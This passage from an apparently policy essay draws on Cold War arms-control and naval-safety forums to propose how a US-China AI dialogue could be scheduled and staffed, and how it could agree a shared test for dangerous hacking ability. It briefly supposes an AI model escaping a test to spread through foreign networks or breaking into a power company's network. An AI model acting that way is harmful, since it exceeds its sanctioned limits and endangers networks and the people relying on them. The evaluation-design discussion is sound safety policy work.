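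This disagreement makes safety harder to discuss. Suppose a Chinese fighter flies very close to an American surveillance aircraft seventy miles off Hainan Island. The American delegation wants to talk about how close the fighter came, while the Chinese delegation wants to know why the surveillance aircraft was there. In April 2001 two such aircraft collided. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The two militaries discussed the collision at a special MMCA meeting in Guam that September and again in Beijing in December, but did not settle the underlying disagreement.

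Pedrozo, who served as a legal adviser in MMCA investigations, complains that Chinese delegations kept using the meetings to object to American surveillance and to arms sales to Taiwan. His account is partisan, and he opposes a full incidents-at-sea agreement with China. A Chinese officer could fairly answer that surveillance flights are the main cause of the encounters. Arms sales to Taiwan, however, have no obvious connection with safety at sea.

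Pedrozo also points out that between 2005 and 2009 most of the interference came from China's civilian maritime agencies, and then from fishing boats and cargo ships. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships stopped in front of the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship, and forced it to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo thinks the crews were clearly acting for the Chinese government. But a Chinese admiral at an MMCA meeting did not command them and could say so, and officers expect to answer only for misconduct by their own service.

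### Cancelled in 2022, restored in 2024

On 5 August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China announced eight countermeasures (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). It cancelled a conversation between regional military commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. It also suspended cooperation on drugs, crime and illegal migration, and talks on climate change. None of these measures had anything to do with how ships or aircraft had behaved. Cancelling the MMCA meetings gave Beijing a way to hurt Washington, because the meetings were already scheduled and Washington valued them.

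Beijing wanted its absence in 2022 to send a signal, and Chinese officials publicly presented the cancellation as a reprisal. This counts against the claim that fixed dates encourage states to attend because they fear what their absence would signal. American officials had that fear in 1980, when they worried that staying away would look like a breach.

The U.S. Naval Institute's comparison attributes the difference to who signed each agreement. The 1972 agreement was signed on behalf of both countries' leaders, whereas the MMCA is a deal between two defence ministries. The article argues that a ministry's signature does not bind the whole Chinese government, and that Beijing has repeatedly ordered its defence ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan. The article therefore recommends a new agreement signed at a summit. This might help, but New START had the highest legal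 standing of the three agreements and its commission did worst.

American officials continued to record encounters while the meetings were suspended. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported a total of about 300 unprofessional and potentially dangerous incidents since September 2021. Biden and Xi agreed the next month to resume military talks, and an MMCA working group met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). The officers reviewed safety incidents from the previous few years.

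The number of unsafe encounters had already fallen by the time the working group met, so the group cannot have caused the fall. A senior American military official who reported the fall declined to explain it but said that American behaviour had not changed (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The more likely cause is an order from Beijing, since Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the region, had said he believed Chinese crews were under orders to be more aggressive. If so, the presidents' agreement may have led to both the calmer flying and the return of the meetings.

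The schedule has since recovered. In November 2024 the two militaries met in Qingdao for the year's second working group and for the annual session, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described as a review of the working groups' activities. They followed the same pattern in 2026, and in Shanghai that November they reviewed how both sides had applied the 2014 rules during the year.

The Chinese navy said the Shanghai meeting was meant to implement the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on its second day. The 1998 agreement would have required a session anyway, but Chinese officials present it as a product of good relations between the two leaders. That means the talks could be cancelled again if those relations worsen.

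### New START's commission

New START, which took effect in 2011, had the strictest wording of the three. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year, and within 45 days once one side proposed a date. The commission had held 19 meetings by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article from the American Society of International Law. The last was in Geneva in October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

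The two governments planned the next session for Cairo at the end of November 2022. They had moved it from Geneva because Russia no longer considered Switzerland neutral after the Swiss joined the sanctions over Ukraine (Bloomberg, 2022). American officials wanted to discuss inspections of nuclear sites, which both sides had paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and Russia was now refusing to resume. Moscow called off the meeting a day before it was due to start. *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov cited technical complaints and political reasons, including the war, and described the decision as "not a cancellation, but a postponement". According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, the decision came from "the political level", which suggests that the specialists would have gone.

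The fixed schedule helped Washington state its case. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to hold the session in time. Officials could establish the second violation without secret evidence because the deadline had passed. But the schedule did not bring the Russians back. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending participation in the treaty. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and in March proposed an emergency session, which Russia promptly refused.

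Other parts of the treaty stopped working as well. Each year the commission was supposed to decide how many missile tests the two sides would share telemetry from, the measurements a missile transmits in flight. Because the commission did not meet, it made no decision and the two sides exchanged no telemetry. Russia also stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States later withheld its own. By the end of 2024 Washington could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It thought Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). In December 2024 Moscow repeated that it would respect the limits but refused to discuss American doubts, which were the kind of problem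 the commission existed to deal with.

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty rather than extend the old one, and Russia replied on 11 February that it would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). In August a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals for now. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that talks should already have begun because the subject required long, meticulous work by experts. By then, the commission in which the two countries' experts used to meet had been idle for almost five years.

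### Why the navies kept meeting

The table sets out how the main interruptions began and ended.

| Meeting | Who called it off | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea review, May 1980 | Nobody; American officials considered it | Invasion of Afghanistan and harassment of the USS Harlan County | Held on schedule, with less entertainment |
| Incidents at Sea review, May 1985 | US Defense Secretary | Killing of an American officer in East Germany | Held six months late |
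| MMCA meetings, August 2022 | Chinese foreign ministry | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Resumed in April 2024, after the presidents had agreed to it |
| New START commission, November 2022 | Russian government | Relations with Washington, including the war in Ukraine | Never met again |

All three forums had a required schedule, so the schedule alone cannot explain why the Soviet-American reviews lasted so much better. Part of the explanation is that the delegates were naval officers who had commanded ships and knew what a dangerous pass felt like. According to Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, the Soviet officers valued the agreement because dealing directly with the U.S. Navy set them apart from the other Soviet services. They would presumably argue at home against cancelling the meetings.

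The reviews also covered a narrow subject, how ships and aircraft behaved near each other, and neither side had to give up a weapon or a claim to territory. New START's commission, by contrast, dealt with the size of both countries' nuclear arsenals. Officials in Moscow had come to see those arsenals as part of the larger conflict over Ukraine, and Ryabkov said that arms control could not be immune to world events.

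Low publicity made it easier to admit mistakes. Today, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, commanders often learn of an alleged offence from social media. After the Pentagon publicised a Chinese fighter's close approach to an American bomber in 2023, Chinese admirals were unlikely to admit that the pilot had flown badly.

Finally, both navies faced the same danger. A collision could kill crews on either side, and each side watched the other. But American aircraft fly along China's coast far more often than Chinese aircraft fly along America's, so Chinese officers have less to gain from making such flights safe. Some may even prefer the flights to feel risky. Paparo believed that Beijing wanted tense encounters, hoping American forces would leave the area.

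### A date for the AI dialogue

The US-China AI dialogue has no fixed schedule, so it lacks the most basic advantage of one, which is that outsiders can tell when a party has broken a promise to meet. The round planned for November is unconfirmed, and each later round will need a new agreement. When Russia stayed away from Cairo, American officials could point to the paragraph it had violated. An AI agreement could include a similar provision in a few lines, requiring at least two sessions a year and setting a deadline for rescheduling.

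Trade talks and summits are a doubtful substitute for a schedule. They bring senior officials together often, but only as long as both sides want lower tariffs. China's list of August 2022 shows that a government can readily drop several unrelated talks at once, and an AI dialogue held within trade consultations would stop when those consultations did, even if the government didn't list it separately. If AI talks had their own date, a government angry about tariffs would at least have to decide separately whether to stop them.

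The choice of delegates also matters. The equivalent of the naval officers would be the people who test models and those who respond to network intrusions. They could judge whether a model broke into a power company's network because of a badly built test or because somebody instructed it to. The same people would need to attend each time to get to know their counterparts.

Export controls on chips could easily disrupt these meetings, as Taiwan and surveillance flights disrupted the MMCA talks. Chinese officials have good reason to raise the controls somewhere, and the trade consultations are the natural place. A session limited to AI incidents since the last meeting would be less vulnerable. The delegates could go through a list of cases, as the navies did, and ask what happened in each and what the other side has changed since.

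The two countries are equally exposed to some dangers but not others. Criminals who use a freely downloadable model to attack hospitals threaten both, and so does a model that escapes from a test and spreads through foreign networks. Each side has something to gain from the other's candour about these threats. Comparing testing methods is less even, because the country with the stronger models may fear teaching more than it learns. American officials might then be as wary of such sessions as Chinese officers are of talks about surveillance flights.

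A Soviet admiral could punish a Soviet pilot, but private companies build most frontier models. An American official who had to explain what a company's model had done would first need to get the facts from the company, and might have no power to order a change. The fishing boats and cargo ships of 2009 exposed a similar gap in the MMCA. For complaints about AI to reach the meeting in usable form, each government would need a domestic rule requiring companies to report serious incidents to the officials who attend. Those incidents may also become public long before the meeting. If so, delegates could not admit a fault as quietly as the Soviet admiral did.

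## Technical working groups that turned treaty terms into procedures

During the Cold War, technical working groups wrote down what counted as destroying a missile launcher. The definition had to be more exact than "well clear", which admirals could work out by talking through one close pass after another. If one government thought a silo was destroyed once its door was off, and the other expected it to be full of earth, they would argue about every silo.

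Officials who weren't in the room can apply the procedures a technical working group produces. An exchange of views may leave both sides better informed, but it produces nothing that either can hold the other to. According to The Straits Times, Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing AI models. That would be an exchange of views unless they also agreed on a text.

### What counts as a destroyed launcher

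The ABM Treaty required both countries to destroy surplus missile defences "within the shortest possible agreed period of time" and left the method and the period to the SCC. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles let a country put new launchers on modern submarines if it retired old ones, such as land-based launchers from before 1964, but it also left open what counted as retiring a launcher.

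The SCC's specialists filled both gaps in three sessions, the last of which ended in June 1974. The full text is in the minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974), now in the CIA's public archive. The two sides first agreed that any method had to disable the launcher without unreasonable delay, and that the other side's national technical means had to be able to detect any attempt to restore it. Restoring it also could not be much quicker than building a new one. This last rule was especially useful because a government that saves little time by restoring an old launcher has little reason to cheat that way.

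| Item | What the 1974 procedures required | What a satellite could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Remove the missiles and equipment; dismantle or destroy the doors, door rails, exhaust ducts, launch tube and headworks; leave the silo open for six months before filling it | An open hole with no door |
| Above-ground launch pad | Wreck an area at least 20 metres across around the launch stand, and the control bunker; take away the fuel tanks; wait six months before covering the site with earth | A broken pad and missing tanks |
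| Missile submarine | Scrap it, remove the missile section or, on some older types, cut out the launch tubes with the hull around them; work in the open, with the hatches open, at shipyards on named coasts | Work at a known shipyard |
| Deadline | Start by the day the replacement submarine begins sea trials; finish within four months for land launchers and six for submarines | The new submarine leaving port |
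| Unfinished American ABM site at Malmstrom, Montana | Cut off the reinforcing rods; leave partly built radar buildings uncovered for six months; bury bare foundations | Abandoned shells of buildings |

The purpose of each step is usually clear, though the procedures don't explain how it would help satellite monitoring. Cloud blocks a satellite's camera, so if a crew filled a silo the day after removing its door, the open hole might never appear in a photograph. The six months allowed many attempts to photograph it. The experts also defined the start of sea trials as the day a submarine first moved under its own power away from the port where it was built or fitted out. Without that definition, a government could have delayed the deadline by calling the first voyages something else.

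Twice a year, at the start of a regular session, each side also reported how many launchers it had dismantled, how many it was still dismantling, and how many new submarine launchers had begun sea trials. The other side's analysts could compare these figures with their photographs instead of guessing which half-demolished sites were supposed to count.

The minutes show that the specialists could settle much by themselves. The Soviet commissioner, General Ustinov, credited working groups under the American general Georgi and the Soviet official V. P. Karpov with the agreement on submarines and notifications. By 5 June the two sides had a joint text, complete except for the paragraph on where submarines could be taken apart. Both sent it home for review, and Washington found no major problems. Moscow's wording for the missing paragraph arrived late on 18 June, and the commissioners met at eleven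 that night. The Americans added the words "or destruction" and put on record that the Atlantic coast included the Gulf Coast. The commissioners initialled the documents after two in the morning.

The procedures took effect on 3 July 1974. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, said that they were still in force and had not been amended, and that the two sides had exchanged the required notifications at the start of the session then in progress. His testimony shows that the procedures were in regular use, though not that each side met every deadline. The task was also fairly easy, because a treaty already required the destruction, many of the launchers were old, and American and Soviet analysts would interpret an open hole in much the same way.

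### The 1958 experts and their disputed report

Sixteen years earlier, scientists from the two blocs had faced a harder problem, which was how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union had both suggested a ban, but the Americans insisted on working out detection before any political talks, while the Soviets thought that technical experts could not solve political problems. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave way in May 1958, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. That summer, experts from eight countries held 30 sessions in Geneva.

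Underground tests gave them the most trouble, because a small explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The experts had seismic measurements from only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, which released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT. They nevertheless agreed that "a workable and effective control system" was feasible. It would have 170 to 180 control posts around the world, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes on land each year would look like five-kiloton explosions, and inspectors would visit the suspicious ones.

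Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October. That month the United States had completed a test series called Hardtack II. Five of its seven underground explosions produced significant seismic waves. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The data suggested that small explosions were much harder to identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, but in November 1959 they agreed to another meeting of scientists, called Technical Working Group 2.

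The scientists disagreed about almost everything, including whether the American seismographs were good enough, and Barth found that each of them took his own country's side. In one dispute, the two delegations proposed different formulas for predicting an explosion's seismic magnitude M from its yield Y in kilotons. The Americans used all their measurements and got M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviets excluded readings that they considered unreliable and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

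The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge for smaller explosions. At one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this difference greatly changes how many earthquakes are at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The American estimate was 25,000 a year and the final Soviet estimate was 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

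American physicists also presented a new theory that a large underground cavity could weaken an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, enough to hide a bomb twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Soviets rejected this as speculation. Albert Latter, who had helped develop the theory, opposed a test ban, and the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked whether he had come to help end testing or to prevent a ban. But Hans Bethe, who supported arms control, also defended the theory, so opposition to a ban cannot fully explain the American position. Barth also found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

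The meeting ended without agreement, partly because Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding, so American requests to update it looked to him like attempts to reopen a deal. In 1963 the nuclear powers settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left underground testing legal. A rule for revising the report's estimates as new data arrived might have helped, though probably not enough to overcome the political disagreement. Because AI models change much faster than earthquakes do, AI specialists would need such a rule even more.

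### Measuring each other's explosions in 1988

The Moscow summit of July 1974 also produced the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each underground test to 150 kilotons. For more than a decade both countries said they were observing the limit, but neither ratified the treaty. In public, they disagreed mainly about how to measure an explosion's yield.

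American seismologists could estimate the yield of a Soviet test from abroad to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains why the estimates also tended to be too high. The Americans had derived their formula largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs seismic waves. Waves travel better through cooler rock, so the same explosion looks larger there. When the Americans applied the Nevada formula to one of their own 80-kiloton tests in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons. The U.S. Air Force corrected its estimates of Soviet tests for only about half the difference that the data suggested, and throughout the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

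President Reagan wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and engineers can work out the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. American officials claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3. In 1987 the two governments brought specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. At the Washington summit that December, the governments agreed to a joint experiment in which each side would measure an explosion at the other's test site with its own technique, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988).

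The explosions took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September, according to FAS. The Nevada result was embarrassing because CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the limit and neither side had a problem with it. The reading was within CORRTEX's stated margin of error, and Soviet scientists had been there for the measurement. If American seismologists had got the same figure for a Soviet test from a distance, Washington might well have called it another likely violation.

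The two governments then wrote a protocol to the 1974 treaty. It let each side measure any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, by cable or with seismic stations, and inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. The visitors could put no more than six sensing cables in each hole for a standard test. They also had to give the host a copy of certain measurements and explain their recording format and computer program in advance. These limits presumably kept visitors from learning how the bomb worked. A Coordinating Group drew up the schedule for each test that the other side chose to check. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making ratification possible, and the treaty took effect on 11 December 1990.

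Van der Vink, who worked for a consortium of seismologists, and Paine, who worked for an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, thought the technical debate had served to delay a complete test ban. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods. Combining independent methods also reduces the error. If Z methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are together accurate to within a factor of 1.5. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test, because it requires a hole to be dug next to the bomb beforehand. A former Pentagon official wrote that opponents of a complete ban saw this as an advantage. The governments may have given their scientists the wrong task, though the scientists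 did carry it out.

### Why two of the groups succeeded

Governments had already agreed to destroy launchers in 1974 and to measure two explosions in 1988, and the experts had to work out how. The scientists of 1958 and 1959 were helping to decide whether there would be a treaty at all, so any number they accepted strengthened or weakened their own government's case. A signed treaty does not always end technical disputes, however. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but the dispute over measurement continued until Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end it.

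Each side could also take its own measurements. American satellites could photograph a Soviet silo, and in 1988 Soviet scientists took their own instruments to Nevada. In 1959, by contrast, the new evidence came from American seismographs recording American explosions, so the Soviets could dismiss both the instruments and the results.

Finally, the successful groups had authority over details. Georgi and Karpov's specialists left one paragraph open, and their capitals approved the rest. The test ban delegations arrived in 1959 with incompatible instructions. The Americans had been told to update the estimates of what a monitoring system could detect, and the Soviets had been told not to renegotiate them. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the test ban scientists also had the hardest science, but governments can check all of these conditions before they send anyone to a meeting.

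### A shared test for dangerous hacking ability

American and Chinese specialists could define a dangerous cyber capability and agree on a test for it. The two countries have no agreement that limits models with such a capability. Specialists asked to decide from scratch which models were dangerous would be in much the same position as the scientists of 1958, because every definition would imply something about whose models to restrict. But the two governments have agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. The specialists could define the capability for that purpose only, for example to decide which models are powerful enough that their theft would call for an alert.

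"Good at hacking" is as vague as "destroyed" was in 1972. A usable definition would have to specify the kind of network, the access the model starts with, whether anyone defends the network, and how much human help and computing the model may use. The two sides might, for instance, call a model dangerous if it could take over a copy of a company's network in at least a quarter of its attempts, without human help and with less than $1,000 worth of computing. They would also have to agree on the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

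Friendly governments have already done some of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States and the European Union but not China. Its first joint text on good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, appeared in July 2026, twenty months after the network began. It advises evaluators to state what they want to measure, write down the full procedure and try to bring out the model's best performance, since an unsuitable prompt can hide an ability. It does not cover tests of AI agents, which raise further problems. American and Chinese specialists would most need guidance on those tests, because a realistic break-in test is a test of an agent.

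The network has worked on agents separately. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it was the network's third joint exercise and lists every member except the United States as a participant. Washington and Beijing trust each other far less than these governments do, so their progress would probably be slower.

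They would also need to calibrate their tests. An American test whose prompts and tools suit American models may underrate a Chinese model, much as the Nevada formula overrated Soviet bombs. To check for this, each side could run its own test on the same publicly downloadable model, and they could compare the results. This would be the nearest equivalent of the 1988 experiment, and neither side would have to let the other into a laboratory. It would show whether the two tests agree, but it would provide little information about the strongest models, which companies usually keep on their own computers.

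| Information | Exchange it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and test conditions | Yes | They contain no method of attack |
| Scoring rules and number of attempts | Yes | Each side needs them to interpret the other's results |
| Scores of a downloadable model | Yes, without the steps of successful attacks | Either side could test the model alone |
| Scores of an unreleased model | At most whether it crossed the agreed threshold | Exact scores would show how far ahead a company is |
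| Test networks and their solutions | No | Developers could train models on them, which would spoil the test |
| Prompts and software that improve hacking | No | They would make the other side's models better attackers |
| Unrepaired flaws that a model finds in real software | No; tell the software's maker | The other side could use them before the maker fixes them |

Prompts and software are the hardest test details to disclose. To find the limit of a model's hacking ability, testers must help it perform as well as it can, and an attacker could use the same prompts and software. The 1974 experts did not have this problem, because knowing how to destroy a silo doesn't help anyone build a missile. But a low score means little to the other side unless it knows how hard the testers tried. As a compromise, each government could keep its prompts secret but report how many weeks its testers had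 worked and how much computing power they had used. This would leave open whether the other side could check the report.

Test questions also have to stay private. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a system trained on a test's contents may score higher than it would on new material. Each government could therefore build its own secret test to a common specification and use the downloadable model to check whether the two tests were equally hard.

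Much of what officials could safely hand over is already public. Chinese officials can download the network's guidance, so giving them a printed copy in Shenzhen or Miami would achieve nothing. The useful work would be agreeing on the specification.

### Who would have to attend

In 1988 the experts came from the laboratories that designed the bombs. Their equivalents in AI mostly work for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, or Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that each government chose its own advisers to the SCC and the agencies they came from, so the SCC could have included such people. An American official could similarly lead a delegation on AI, with engineers from several companies as advisers.

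But companies have an interest in the result. If a company's model scored just above a proposed threshold, its engineers would have a reason to argue for a higher one. Van der Vink and Paine partly blame a similar conflict of interest for the slow progress towards a test ban, since the institutions that judged whether a ban could be verified opposed more restrictions. Engineers may also be reluctant to discuss their methods in front of foreign competitors. It might work better if companies briefed their own governments beforehand and government testers negotiated.

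The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025 it hosted the network's members and people from industry in San Diego to discuss automated tests, and it has since published draft guidance, according to NIST (2026). It therefore knows both the methods and the companies. Chinese officials may still be wary of CAISI because NIST says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues the controls on chip exports.

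China has no exact equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, brings together universities and research institutes and deals with foreign AI safety institutes. It could supply scientists, but it cannot order a company to hand over test results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, tests models and is closer to the government. If China sent only academics to meet US officials, they could discuss a definition but not commit to it. An official from the industry ministry or the internet regulator would have to lead the Chinese side, with researchers as advisers.

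Intelligence agencies in both countries also have staff who know a great deal about breaking into networks and could judge better than most academics whether a test is realistic. But if these staff attended the meetings, each side would suspect the other of using them to learn how to attack it, so the staff would probably have to advise their delegations from home.

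## Compliance questions between Washington and Moscow

After the SCC's specialists defined in 1974 what counted as a destroyed missile launcher, analysts in either country could notice a launcher that did not fit the definition. Their government then needed a way to ask about it without publicly accusing the other side of cheating. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1979 that such questions took up only a small fraction of the SCC's time, but critics and defenders have judged the commission mainly by how it handled them.

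### From a satellite photograph to a reply

American questions began with intelligence analysts, who compared data from satellites and other sensors with the text of the agreements. If something looked wrong, a National Security Council working group reviewed the evidence, and the president decided whether to raise the matter in Geneva. Buchheim thought it sensible to leave out trivial questions and any that would expose an intelligence source or tie up more analysts and satellites than the answer was worth. Each question had to relate to a term of an agreement, so American officials could not simply ask what the Soviets were building.

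The commissioners usually told each other in advance what they would bring up. A senior intelligence officer in the American delegation advised on protecting sources. For the most sensitive subjects, the two commissioners met with only their deputies and executive secretaries present, but still read out formal statements. The Soviet delegates had written instructions for everything they said. They reported the American arguments to Moscow, where a group from several agencies prepared the replies, according to Everard's *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*.

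Small departures from routine could cause suspicion. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, once asked the Soviets to host twice in a row because the usual American meeting room was unavailable. The guests normally spoke first, so the Soviets wondered what he wanted to say before they spoke.

A reply could take months if it had to wait for the next regular session. Sometimes the reply satisfied the analysts or the activity stopped; otherwise, each side repeated its position at the next session. Graybeal advised his government to get its facts straight before asking and to think several moves ahead. In particular, officials had to check whether an American programme was open to the same complaint.

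The Soviets also insisted that the questioning be roughly equal. According to Buchheim, if Soviet activities drew too much attention, they would find something for the Americans to defend. Graybeal thought only one Soviet question, about shelters over American missile silos, reflected a real concern.

### Why the proceedings were secret

Buchheim credited the SCC's privacy rule with much of the commission's success, because it let delegates be blunt with each other. They even used the word "cheating." He thought the Soviets would accept almost any language in private but react badly to the same words in public.

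Graybeal added that delegates could discuss an ambiguous activity before outsiders decided that it was a violation and that the agreements were collapsing. Alexei Arbatov, a Soviet arms control expert whom Everard quotes, similarly said that treaties of this kind were so technical that misunderstandings were bound to occur, and that publicity would turn these misunderstandings into political conflicts.

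Secrecy also made it harder to answer critics at home. Senator Edmund Muskie complained at the 1979 hearing that people would sooner believe a specific, unanswered charge than a general assurance that all was well. In *Reader's Digest*, former defence secretary Melvin Laird had accused the Soviets of flagrant violations. Graybeal told the senators that Laird had stretched the facts, but he said so in a closed session.

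Senator John Glenn also said that a president who had spent months selling a treaty to the public would be reluctant to accuse the other side of breaking it soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unanswered question would fester and undermine the agreement. Congress was badly placed to check who was right. Six committees received a record of any understanding that the SCC reached, but not the minutes of the working group that prepared the questions, so they could not easily tell which questions officials had decided not to ask.

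The privacy rule restricted the two governments less than its requirement of joint consent suggests. According to Graybeal, the negotiators of the regulations had made clear that neither commissioner could stop his government from publishing. In February 1978 Washington released a paper on the compliance cases, and Moscow objected the following month. The Soviets had also complained when American publications reported suspected violations before a special session in early 1975.

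Graybeal proposed keeping a discussion private until it ended and then considering whether to publish the result. This seems a reasonable compromise. The Soviets did not formally repeat their objection in the sixteen months after March 1978, and they kept answering questions. Publishing the result would also have partly addressed Muskie's complaint.

### The questions of the 1970s

The fullest public record of these questions is the State Department's *Compliance With SALT I Agreements* (July 1979), which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted with its hearing. The department published it a month after the two countries signed SALT II, when the administration wanted the Senate to approve that treaty and had a strong reason to present the earlier record favourably. Soviet answers appear only in American summaries. But the report also describes American concessions, which the department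 had less reason to exaggerate.

**Suspected missile silos.** In 1973 American analysts noticed the Soviets digging additional silos of a different design. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (Heritage Foundation, 1978) puts the number at about 150. New missile silos would have broken the Interim Agreement, but the Soviets said these were protected launch control centres. Further intelligence supported that answer, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977.

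Critics objected to both the pace and the outcome. The conservative Heritage Foundation noted that the silos had doors and suspension equipment like those of a missile launcher, but thought the Soviets were unlikely to risk hiding 150 missiles in them. Senator Gordon Humphrey complained that seven years passed between the first construction in 1970 and the end of the discussion, and that Washington had merely accepted the Soviet position. Everard replies that American officials asked about the silos in June 1973, within months of noticing the latest ones, and that the agreement did not restrict control centres. Graybeal dated the first compliance questions in the SCC to early 1975, so the 1973 inquiry probably went through another diplomatic channel.

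The ABM Treaty prohibited testing ordinary air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning as a defence against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974, a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system appeared to track ballistic missiles during test flights. The Soviets might have been adapting the SA-5 for missile defence, or using its radar only to measure how their missiles flew.

The Soviets denied any test in an ABM mode and said that the treaty allowed radars to serve as measuring instruments on a test range. The Americans had made this defence easier in April 1972 by announcing that they would not count such uses as violations. The activity stopped soon after the exchange, though this may have been because the Soviet engineers had finished their measurements rather than because the Americans had raised the question. Ronald Reagan's administration later judged that the Soviets had probably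 broken the same rule in other tests.

The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation declared that it would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger than the biggest existing light missile. The Soviets, who had already rejected this definition, then deployed the SS-19. According to the Heritage Foundation, it had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, compared with 69 for the missile it replaced.

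An agreed limit on silos did not prevent this. It allowed silo dimensions to grow by 10 to 15 per cent, and a silo 15 per cent deeper and wider has about 52 per cent more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The Americans raised the SS-19 in early 1975, but the SCC soon dropped the issue because the SALT II negotiators were working on the definition of a heavy missile. The definition they chose counted the SS-19 as light. Graybeal's explanation was that the Soviets took the letter of an agreement seriously and gave no weight to one-sided American statements.

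**Concealment.** The ban on deliberate concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. In 1974 the Soviets hid more of their missile work than before, and the Americans raised this with them. By early 1975 American analysts no longer saw the concealment increasing. In 1977 a large net appeared over a silo at a Soviet test range. The Soviets said the agreement did not apply to the net, but later took it down.

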